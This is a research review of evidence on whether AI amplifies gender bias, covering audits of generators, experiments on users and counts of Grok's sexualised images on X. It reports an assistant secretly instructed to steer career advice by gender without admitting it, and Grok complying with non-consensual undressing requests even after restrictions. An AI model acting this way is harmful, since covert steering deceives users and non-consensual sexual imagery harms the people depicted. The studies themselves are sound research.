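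Later tests of English stories mostly find that women are overrepresented. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), researchers had language models write stories about people in 106 occupations. More than 80% of the characters were women in 35 occupations, while men passed that share in five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared AI-generated workers in 41 occupations with US labour statistics and found that women were modestly overrepresented on average. The excess was largest in high-status jobs such as engineer and software developer, while manual jobs remained strongly male. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) found a difference of about 2% between the numbers of women and men.

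A model can write about more women overall and still keep its stereotypes. For example, raising the share of women from 10% to 30% among builders and from 85% to 97% among nurses hardly weakens the stereotype about who does which job.

In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) looked for when in training the extra women appear. They used OLMo 3, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. They asked each copy for stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's gender. Even before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the model wrote a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations they checked. Each later stage raised the odds of a woman further, until they were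 3.14 times as high as at the start. For an occupation that began with equal numbers of women and men, that would mean women in 76% of stories.

The training examples don't explain this, because those used in the first of the later stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and linked most of the 15 occupations with men. Part of the first jump could come from the prompt, which the researchers had to word differently for the untrained assistant. But they used the same prompt for the three later copies, and the odds still rose from 2.31 to 3.14 times the starting level. The result resembles the overshooting correction described in the previous section, though nobody has shown that OLMo's developers were trying to correct anything.

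Later training put more women in the stories, but it added less variety to stories about women than to stories about men. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the person's gender, the stories about men became clearly more varied in content after later training. For women, the gain was smaller after the first stage and not significant after the other two.

The language of the prompt may matter even more than training. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria about who usually does 22 jobs and household tasks. They then put the same questions to eight language models, whose answers broadly matched those of local people. But when they asked the models for a film, podcast or video featuring someone in one of these roles, the characters were more often men than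 the direct answers implied. The average shift was 0.72 points on a scale from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women). The shift was significant for prompts in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant for India, Kenya and Nigeria when the prompts were in English.

Whether this counts as amplification depends on the baseline. The generated media contained more men than local people's views of these roles would suggest, so by that baseline the models amplified a skew. But the share of men was close to the roughly 75% found in studies of film and television, so the models may only have reproduced the bias of the media they were trained on. Kazemi and colleagues reduced the shift by adding instructions to the prompt, but some versions of the prompt then produced too many women.

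Any skew that audits in English miss in other languages would matter for the EU, where most people use another language. The four other languages in this study are all Asian or African, and the evidence for European ones is sparse and mixed. Gadhia and colleagues cite a study of English and Italian by Casula and colleagues, in which models still reproduced gender biases and had trouble with gender-neutral wording. They also cite Timoleon's comparison with Swiss labour statistics, which found a skew towards women.

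### Pictures and video

Most image generators show too many men. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of models that people can run on their own computers. Men appeared in 76.4% of them. In the US workforce, 74% of elementary school teachers are women, but one version showed women in only 17% of its pictures of teachers. Women make up 48% of scientists but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the version.

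The skew did not fall steadily as the models improved. Men made up 77.0% of the pictures from the oldest version, 77.3% from the next, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from the newest, SD 3 Medium. Gupta and Brown describe SDXL, the most skewed of the four, as one of the most widely adopted versions. In the newest version's pictures, the share of women was still about 20 percentage points lower on average than in the workforce.

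Across the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female, 57.6% of the pictures showed men. This is bias, but not quite the amplification of stereotypes, which would have produced an even higher share of women in these jobs than in reality. The models instead overrepresented men in almost every occupation, which enlarged the male majority in some and shrank or reversed the female majority in others.

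Commercial products show a milder version of the same skew. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* tested generators available in the summer of 2025. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, works for the company that makes the testing tool. In mostly male occupations, men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures and made up 81.1% of US workers. In balanced occupations, the figures were 68.3% and 49.8%, and in mostly female ones, 22.5% and 17.0%. Contreras writes that men were underrepresented in this last group, but his figures show slightly more men in the pictures than in the workforce. On average, the generators exaggerated the male majority in mostly male occupations but not the female majority in mostly female ones.

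A small test of Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator, suggests that the wording of a prompt can affect how often men appear in the pictures. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named an occupation and in 65.7% when it described what the person did. The researchers made only 134 pictures, and did so while preparing a dataset, not as a full audit.

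Image generators from two leading companies have skewed toward opposite genders. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for photorealistic pictures of "a person", "an individual", "a human being" and "someone", and made 1,600 pictures with each model. Women appeared in 93.7% of Google's pictures, while men appeared in 70.6% of OpenAI's. Rewording the prompt could reverse the result. OpenAI's model produced a man 99.2% of the time for "a human being", but a woman 72.5% of the time for "someone".

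Balestri also estimated how old the people looked, which allows a rough check on the link between women and youth. In OpenAI's pictures, the average estimated age fell from 33.7 for "a human being", which almost always produced a man, to 29.0 for "someone", which usually produced a woman, as expected from Guilbeault and colleagues' results. But in Google's pictures, the prompts that produced the most women also produced the oldest people. These are averages for whole prompts, so they can't show whether women looked younger than men in either company's pictures.

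The evidence on video points more to AI repeating existing disparities than amplifying them. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) tested videos from OpenAI's Sora depicting 17 occupations and 7 awards, and found that their gender and racial associations mirrored real disparities. Prompts meant to reduce bias generally weakened these associations, but sometimes shifted harmful ones towards already marginalised groups.

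### Medical answers

Gender bias in answers about symptoms could delay treatment. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini with identical neurological symptoms, changing only the patient's gender. All three model families rated the urgency differently for women and men. The largest difference was about 88 percentage points.

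Part of the explanation is that the tested models tended to diagnose young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain. The condition is more common in young women, so a doctor would also consider gender, and some difference in the diagnosis may be justified. But that doesn't mean a woman's case is less urgent, because a common explanation for her symptoms doesn't rule out a more dangerous one.

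*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that biases were stable within each model but differed between models. Allowing the models to leave a patient's sex unspecified made them assign one less often but did not remove the differences in diagnosis. As with hiring, an instruction that makes a model's answers look more neutral may leave its decisions largely unchanged.

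### Does this support the claim about information?

Bentzen's claim that AI "is already amplifying gender bias" is true of some products but too broad for AI in general. The evidence is strongest for image generators, because people use many of them to make pictures for publication, and most show a smaller share of women than the workforce has. In recent tests of English text, the most common error is including too many women, which can't be an amplification of the old skew towards men.

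Overrepresenting women and favoring women applicants are also gender biases under a neutral definition. But they give little support to Bentzen's summary, which concerns negative effects on gender equality and the reversal of earlier progress. A slightly better chance of an interview for women is neither of these, though it may be unfair to the men.

The audits also don't match how people use these products. Auditors usually weight every occupation equally, but users may ask for a thousand pictures of managers for every picture of a florist. Auditors also tend to use neutral prompts, although users often specify a woman or a man. They count every output, while a user might discard four pictures and publish the fifth.

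The most direct tests would involve asking chatbots about the news and public life. A researcher could ask for leading economists or vaccine experts, calculate the share of women among the people named and cited, and compare it with the share of women in the field and in newspaper coverage of it. None of the audits above measured this, although it is much closer to Bentzen's subject than a yes-or-no decision about a job applicant.

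## Experiments on people who see or use AI output

A skewed picture or biased advice can amplify bias in society only if it changes what someone believes, writes or does. Audits can't show whether that happens, because the output goes to a researcher rather than a user who might act on it. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) found that four leading models advised women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men, but they write that establishing any effect on careers "requires behavioral and longitudinal evidence". Experiments can supply some of the behavioural evidence by randomly assigning some people to see or use biased material and comparing them with people who did not.

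### Searching for pictures of people at work

Guilbeault and colleagues, who found that women look younger than men in online images, also tested how such images affect people. In November 2023 they recruited 500 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 459 finished the task. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and ethnicity. The researchers pre-registered the experiment, publicly recording their hypotheses beforehand.

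One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations. For each one, they uploaded a picture they had found, said whether it showed a woman or a man, and estimated the average age of people in that occupation. The control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars, then estimated the average age of people in each occupation and said which gender was more likely to work in it. Their answers show what people believed without first looking at pictures of the occupation.

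People who uploaded a picture of a woman estimated the average age of people in the occupation to be 5.46 years lower than people who uploaded a picture of a man did. The pictures may not have caused this gap, because participants chose their own. Someone who already thought of dancers as young women may have picked a picture of one. Compared with the control group, people who uploaded a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher. These shifts add up to only 2.39 years, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 5.46 years.

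A better estimate takes existing beliefs into account. People in the control group put the average age 2.15 years lower for occupations they thought were mostly female than for those they thought were mostly male. People who had searched for pictures gave estimates about 3 years lower when they uploaded a picture of a woman than when they uploaded one of a man, a gap 0.84 years wider than the control group's. These figures adjust for differences between occupations and between participants. Searching for pictures therefore seems to have widened an existing gap by about 39%. The comparison is inexact because it compares the gender that one group believed to be typical with the gender in the pictures that the other group chose. Some participants may also have based their guesses partly on the age of the person in the picture, without changing their view of women in general.

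According to the paper's abstract, the searches also amplified bias in hiring preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. The more the control group associated an occupation with men, the older their ideal new employee was (a correlation of 0.58). These people had not searched for pictures of the occupations, so their preferences can't be evidence of the pictures' effect.

In an earlier experiment, *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) asked 423 US adults to look up occupations in either Google Images or Google News, or to search for unrelated things. Participants then rated each occupation from −1 (female) to 1 (male). In the Google Images group, the average rating was 0.06 further from neutral than in either of the other groups. This difference is small, but it was much larger for some occupations. The average rating for "model", for instance,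 was −0.62 after pictures and −0.32 after text.

Reading news text made no measurable difference compared with searching for apples or guitars. One likely reason is that an article can mention a doctor without giving the doctor's gender, while a photograph usually shows it. Pictures still had a stronger effect when the text did mention gender. People who uploaded gendered pictures gave ratings 0.41 from neutral on average, compared with 0.35 for people who uploaded gendered text. If the same is true of AI output, the excess of men in AI-generated pictures may affect people more than the excess of women in AI-written stories.

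Both experiments used pictures that Google's software selected and ranked, not output from generative AI. The results are relevant to Bentzen's claim if "AI" includes search engines, but the pictures came from sources such as blogs, businesses, news sites and stock photo libraries.

### Pictures of financial managers

Glickman and Sharot (2024) did use AI-generated pictures in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 headshots of financial managers, and 85% of them showed white men. In the United States, men of all races hold 44.3% of these jobs. The model is now old, but the newer version that Gupta and Brown tested still overrepresented men.

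Glickman and Sharot recruited 100 people and showed them sets of six faces, each showing a man and a woman from three groups (white, Asian and Black). In each of 100 rounds, participants clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of them then looked at the AI-generated images of managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, for another 100 rounds. The other half looked at fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Everyone then repeated the first task.

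People who saw the AI pictures chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. In the fractal group, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between these changes is 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations, which researchers usually regard as a small to medium effect. With only 50 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task produced a similar result.

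These figures mix gender with race. When the three groups of women are combined, participants picked a woman 46.3% of the time before seeing the AI pictures and 41.6% afterwards. In the fractal group, women's share rose from 50.8% to 52.2%. Asian women accounted for about two-thirds of the fall after the AI pictures, while white women's share barely changed. This roughly matches the pictures participants saw, 11% of which showed white women and only 1% women of any other race.

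The experiment is good evidence that AI pictures can affect a judgement about gender, at least briefly, but weaker evidence that they change beliefs. Participants knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers, and they answered the same question immediately before and after seeing them. Some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or clicked on a face because it resembled the ones they had just seen.

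### Is AI more influential than other people?

Glickman and Sharot also report that people pick up more bias from AI than from each other, based on a separate task unrelated to gender. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers said "more sad" 65% of the time.

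The system exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a bias of 3 points, it reproduced that bias without amplifying it. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, its output was "more sad" every time. This fits the theory that training for accuracy rewards amplifying a bias when the evidence is weak.

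A new group of 50 people then judged faces and saw the AI's answer after giving their own. Before seeing any of the AI's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six rounds, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time. Another group saw answers from people and showed no significant change. Participants switched their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with a person.

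The AI's answers were more biased than the people's, which could have explained the whole difference. Glickman and Sharot therefore swapped the labels for two more groups:

| What participants saw | What the researchers told them | Average rise in "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answers | AI | 6.4 points |
| AI's answers | Another person | 3.9 points |
| People's answers | AI | 2.5 points |
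| People's answers | Another person | 0.9 points (not significant) |

Both the content of the answers and the belief that they came from an AI seem to have mattered.

This may not apply to gender. People may defer to a computer about the average mood of 12 faces because they expect it to be good at such calculations, but they already have opinions about women and men. The experiment on financial managers had no group who saw equally skewed pictures chosen by people, such as a bank's stock photographs, so it can't show that AI pictures influence people more than older kinds do.

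Accurate AI can also improve people's judgement. In another of the experiments, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. Their estimates rose when they worked with a biased one that exaggerated the share. The two algorithms influenced them about equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less.

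### Writing with a biased assistant

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, tested whether bias in a chatbot gets into what its users write. They gave 123 undergraduates a short biography of a fictional student and asked them to write that student a career plan. The biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote without AI, while the others had to consult one of two versions of Llama 3.3 70B at least three times. The researchers gave both versions hidden instructions. One was to base its suggestions only on the student's experience and skills, and the other was to steer women towards typically female jobs and men towards typically male ones, without admitting it.

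A program then labelled each sentence as "agentic" (about goals, independence or achievement) or "communal" (about warmth or cooperation). The researchers also checked whether the recommended job was stereotypical for the fictional student's gender, meaning that people of that gender held more than 60% of such jobs in the United States.

| | No AI | Neutral AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic sentences in plans for men | 75.0% | 67.6% | 72.3% |
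| Agentic sentences in plans for women | 63.2% | 64.4% | 48.1% |
| Plans that recommended a stereotypical job | 45.0% | 39.0% | 71.4% |

The biased assistant had a large effect, almost entirely on the plans for women. In the biased group, 70% of the plans for women recommended a typically female job, compared with 15% in the neutral group. Nobody in either AI group reported noticing anything unusual about the suggestions.

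Hossain and colleagues conclude that students "can unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes" this way, but they measured only the students' text, not their beliefs. A student in a hurry could have accepted the chatbot's suggestion without thinking any differently about women. A biased reference or career plan can still harm the person it describes, whatever its writer believes.

The bias was also deliberate and strong, so the experiment shows what could happen if a company or a hostile actor rigged an assistant, and is less informative about ordinary chatbots. With the neutral instructions, the gap between plans for men and women was too small to distinguish from chance. The students given that version recommended stereotypical jobs slightly less often than those who wrote without AI, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant may reduce stereotyping. But that difference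 could easily be due to chance, and most people don't use a chatbot instructed to ignore stereotypes.

Earlier studies of writing with AI have had different results. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues in which students wrote peer reviews in German, and neither the AI's suggestions nor the students' writing showed significant gender bias. They also cite Baumler and Daumé, who found that biased word suggestions made stories more stereotypical, but suggestions that went against the stereotype didn't cancel out the writers' own tendencies. If that result is general, a corrected assistant may not fully undo the harm done by a biased one.

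### Telling people that AI wrote it

In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested whether people treat biased statements differently when they know that AI may be the source. They mixed 20 statements from Google's Spanish autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings", with 20 factual ones written by people, such as "Women tend to hold fewer positions of power". The participants, 122 Spanish speakers recruited through Prolific, rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) in two rounds five days apart. In one condition, the researchers told participants that AI had generated some of the statements, but not which ones.

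The warning did not significantly change how participants rated the autocomplete statements or how quickly they responded. The median rating was 3 with or without the warning, and the median response time was 2.93 seconds without it and 2.97 seconds with it. The only significant effect was that participants took 0.31 seconds longer to rate the statements written by people after the warning. This effect was clear only among those who received the warning in the second round.

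This null result counts against the idea that a general warning makes people more sceptical of biased material. It doesn't show that the material is harmless, because participants saw the same kind of biased statements with or without the warning, and the researchers did not test whether reading them changed anyone's views. A label on each statement might have worked differently from a vague notice about all of them. Autocomplete also depends partly on what people often search for, so it isn't purely the product of AI.

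### Deepfakes, abuse and political ambition

Few experiments have tested how sexual deepfakes affect politicians. The most direct is *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, a pre-registered experiment with 1,904 people in the United States. Participants saw a mock social media feed with an explicit, private or ordinary image of an invented male or female politician. The explicit images lowered ratings of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and made participants less willing to vote for them. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the images damaged male politicians more than female politicians.

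This supports Bentzen's view that sexualised attacks can undermine a politician's credibility, but not the idea that voters punish a woman more than a man for the same kind of image. Women could still lose more overall if attackers target them more often. Suppose a man loses 6% of his vote when he is the subject of a deepfake and a woman loses 4%, but attackers target ten women for every man. Women would then suffer most of the damage, even though each deepfake harmed a woman less than a man. The size of the effect on real politicians is uncertain, because voters know much more about a sitting minister than these participants knew about an invented candidate.

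Exposing a deepfake as false may not repair the damage. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which fake videos harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. These videos were not sexual, so the result may not apply to fake nudes.

The evidence that seeing such attacks puts people off politics is weaker. The experiment on explicit deepfakes found no sign that they reduced participants' political ambition. *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away* used real insults, sexist comments and violent threats from Facebook and Twitter. The researchers expected this exposure to make people less willing to post about politics online, take part offline or run for office, but overall it did not.

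Expecting abuse may affect people's willingness to run for office more than seeing an example of it. Bondeli (2024), of Yale University, surveyed 4,582 Americans and found that they overestimated politicians' risk of facing threats, harassment and violence. Women overestimated it by more than average. When he gave randomly chosen respondents more accurate information, they became slightly more willing to run. Fear of abuse seems to deter some people, and campaigns that exaggerate the risk could discourage the women they aim to protect.

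These results concern bystanders and potential candidates, who may react differently from victims. According to the University of Basel's *Online abuse pushes women out of politics*, women report more often than men that attacks on them hinder their political work or lead them to withdraw. Researchers can't ethically make deepfakes of randomly chosen women candidates to test how victims react, so evidence about victims has to come from surveys and records of who leaves politics.

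### How far the results apply outside experiments

Most of these experiments measured people's reactions within minutes. In the financial manager test, participants looked at the AI pictures for two and a half minutes in total. Glickman and Sharot write that more research is needed to establish how long the effect lasts.

In the 2024 experiment on Google Images, participants took an implicit association test immediately after the searches and again three days later. The test measures how quickly people link men with science and women with the arts. After three days, the picture group still showed a stronger association than the control group. But psychologists dispute how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and colleagues describe its results as only suggestive. They did not ask participants to rate the occupations again, so it is unknown whether the change in participants' stated views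 lasted.

The samples also limit how far the results apply to the EU. Participants in the two Google Images experiments were American, and those in the student-writing experiment came from a single university course. Glickman and Sharot recruited participants through Prolific, as did Serrano and colleagues, and Prolific users may be better than most people at guessing what a study is about. Men made up nearly three-quarters of the participants in both the student-writing and the autocomplete experiments.

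The effects in everyday life could be larger or smaller than in these tests. Someone who sees skewed pictures every day for years may be influenced more than someone who sees them for a few minutes. But participants saw little that contradicted the pictures. In everyday life, a person whose bank manager is a woman has a reason to doubt an image generator that almost always draws bank managers as men.

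## What deployed image tools and feeds have done

In most of the experiments, researchers controlled what participants saw. On a real platform, users choose what to request from an image tool and ranking software selects the posts they see, so researchers have to gather evidence by counting what appears. The best-documented case for image tools is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X.

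### Grok on X

Grok has a public account on X. In late 2025, anyone could mention it in a reply to someone else's photograph and ask for a change, such as putting the person in a bikini. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. It didn't need consent from the people pictured, many of whom had posted the original photographs.

Grok had done this before. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies behind AI-generated intimate images, cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, dates a surge in requests to 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million from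 then to 8 January, also nine days, about 14 times as many.

A new feature may also have contributed. South West Londoner refers to the launch of Grok's image generation on 29 December, but Grok was already posting images by then, so the launch probably expanded an existing feature. The counts can't separate its effect from that of Musk's post.

On 8 January (9 January according to Futurism (2026)), X limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users. This significantly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still undress people. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. According to DW, this applied to all users, including subscribers, and X also introduced location-based blocks. The first restriction came nine days after the surge began, and the second came about two weeks after it began.

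Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok's account ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could continue making such images in private.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test of the chatbot by nine journalists, six men and three women, after the announcement. They gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and said that the people shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. With so few requests, the fall could be due to chance. In 17 of the 45 mid-January cases where Grok complied, the journalists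 had told it that the purpose was to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, so Grok's behaviour was technically avoidable.

Grok also complied when the person was a man. The journalists did not report separate results for men and women, but the test gives no reason to think that the model itself singled out women the way its users did. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covers 20,000 images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January. Of those that showed a person in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, 81% showed women.

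Bouchaud also tried to estimate the gender of the users who requested images. Only 30% of them had a face in their profile picture, and software classified 83% of those faces as male. First names, where users gave them, produced nearly the same figure. The agreement between the two methods gives the estimate some support, but it is still rough, because a profile picture can show anyone and most users had neither a face nor a recognisable name.

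The software recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images, so most of the people pictured were probably not famous. The six public figures it found most often were all men, including Donald Trump, Musk and the footballer Lionel Messi. The women looked younger than the men, with a median estimated age of 22.5 against 31.5. This gap is wider than the one Guilbeault and colleagues found in online images, but it partly reflects whose photographs users chose to alter.

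Individual cases show some of the harm. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who found a sexualised picture of herself on 5 January and told Grok to delete it, writing that she had not given permission. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted photographs of themselves with harmless requests. Other users replied asking for degrading or sexual versions, and Grok complied. According to Indicator, Grok also added a bikini to an image of the body of a woman an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis, and accepted a request to add a swastika bikini to a photograph of a Holocaust survivor.

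### Three counts of the images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit group that campaigns against online hate. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results: 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, of which 101 probably showed children. CCDH then multiplied each share by the total number of images:

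12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children. The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of how many it would have found if it had checked every image.

| | Images examined | Dates | What they contained | Estimate for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised; 0.5% sexualised and probably of children | 3.0 million; 23,000 of children |
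| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised images of women | 1.8 million of women |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, of which 81% showed women | None |

These results agree more closely than they appear to. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure, while CCDH included men and children. If women made up 81% of the 53% of images in Bouchaud's collection that showed people in minimal clothing, women in minimal clothing appeared in about 43% of the images, close to the 41% in the New York Times count. The dates and definitions differ, so the match is partly luck, but it would be hard to explain if either count were badly wrong.

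All three relied on AI to classify the images. Conger and colleagues used one model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud used a Google model and checked 100 images. The MLex article *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) describes CCDH's classification as AI-assisted, but a CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that the sample was "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked what the software had flagged.

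The random sample was so large that the sampling error in the estimate of 3 million is only about 30,000. Sampling error matters more for the estimate of children, which depends on 101 images. Even if CCDH classified every image correctly, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. Age is also hard to judge, since nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an altered photograph.

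About 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, and a manual check found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, less than a third of CCDH's estimate of 23,000. But Bouchaud's collection was not a random sample and mostly predates the surge, and CCDH's definition covered more than clothing. Both results imply thousands of images, but only CCDH's supports the higher figure.

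Other counts vary widely with the method used. The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot (2026). Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, made a deliberately conservative estimate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks looked only at images it observed on one day, before most of the surge, and tried to identify those made without consent.

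The main limitation of the larger estimates is that they don't account for consent. CCDH's definition depends on what a picture shows, so it would include Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, a model's request for a new swimsuit in her own holiday photograph, and a picture of someone who doesn't exist. The 3 million are therefore sexualised images, of which an unknown number are non-consensual intimate images (NCII). Many would not meet a strict definition of intimate imagery because a bikini is not nudity, though a fake bikini picture may still distress a woman whose colleagues see it.

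People who repeat the estimates often drop the qualifications. Vergnolle wrote in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (December 2026) that users had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This presents CCDH's estimate as a minimum. It also describes all the images CCDH classed as sexualised as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that some of them might not fit.

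None of the counts covers Grok's app and website, where outsiders can't see the images. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, had linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. The counts also don't show how many women were affected, since users could alter the same woman's photograph many times.

The numbers support the theory that easier production leads to more abuse. Users needed no skill, no special software and, at first, no money. When X began to charge, the number of images fell sharply. But the daily totals include every kind of image, and some users may have moved to the private app, so the fall in public images may overstate any fall in abuse.

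Conger and colleagues compare the Grok case with MrDeepFakes, once one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found 43,000 videos there in November 2023, which showed 3,800 people and had been viewed more than 1.5 billion times. In nine days, Grok posted more than 40 sexualised images of women for every video on the site. The comparison is of limited use, because the videos were sexually explicit and took much more work to make. Grok's pictures were usually milder, but they appeared under the women's own posts, where friends and employers could see them.

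Regulators have not yet reached a conclusion. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material.

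### Where the 98% and 99% come from

Politicians and journalists often say that 95% to 98% of deepfakes are pornographic and that 99% of those target women. These figures come from two commercial surveys of online videos, both conducted before most of today's tools existed.

The first was by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake-detection software. For *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) searched the web in June and July 2019 and found 14,678 deepfake videos. Pornography sites hosted 96% of them, with 13,254 on nine sites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 on mainstream pornography sites.

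The percentage depends heavily on how the company searched. A website that hosts only deepfake pornography is easy to count, because every video on it qualifies. Deepfakes on YouTube are scattered among billions of other videos, and a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues therefore counted only videos from YouTube channels that mainly published deepfakes, along with search results from three smaller video sites. A fake clip of a president that a comedian posted on an ordinary channel would not be in the total. If the search missed 10,000 such clips, the true share of pornography was 57% rather than 96%.

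The audit also could not cover videos that people shared privately. In IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*, Ajder said the team had largely skipped the dark web and had not looked much beyond the English-speaking internet. Some of these gaps probably included pornography as well, so the 96% figure could be too high or too low.

The company examined the five largest suitable pornography sites to determine the sex of the people shown. It took names from the videos' titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database about notable people. Every person it identified was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. But this method works only for people famous enough to be in the database. A fake video of a schoolteacher made by her former boyfriend would not produce a match, even if he had uploaded it to one of these sites under her real name.

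In 2019, deepfake pornography almost always used women's faces, while other deepfakes used men's faces somewhat more often than women's. On the 14 YouTube channels, 61% of the people were men. A single figure for all deepfakes would hide the difference between pornography and other deepfakes.

The higher figures come from Security Hero, a website about identity fraud protection. Its 2023 report covered 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites. According to Euronews (2023), the report found that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the people targeted in those were women. Two members of the Northern Ireland Assembly used these figures in a debate, and FactCheckNI traced them to this report. The 95% figure probably comes from Deeptrace, which later changed its name to Sensity and gave a range of 90% to 95%.

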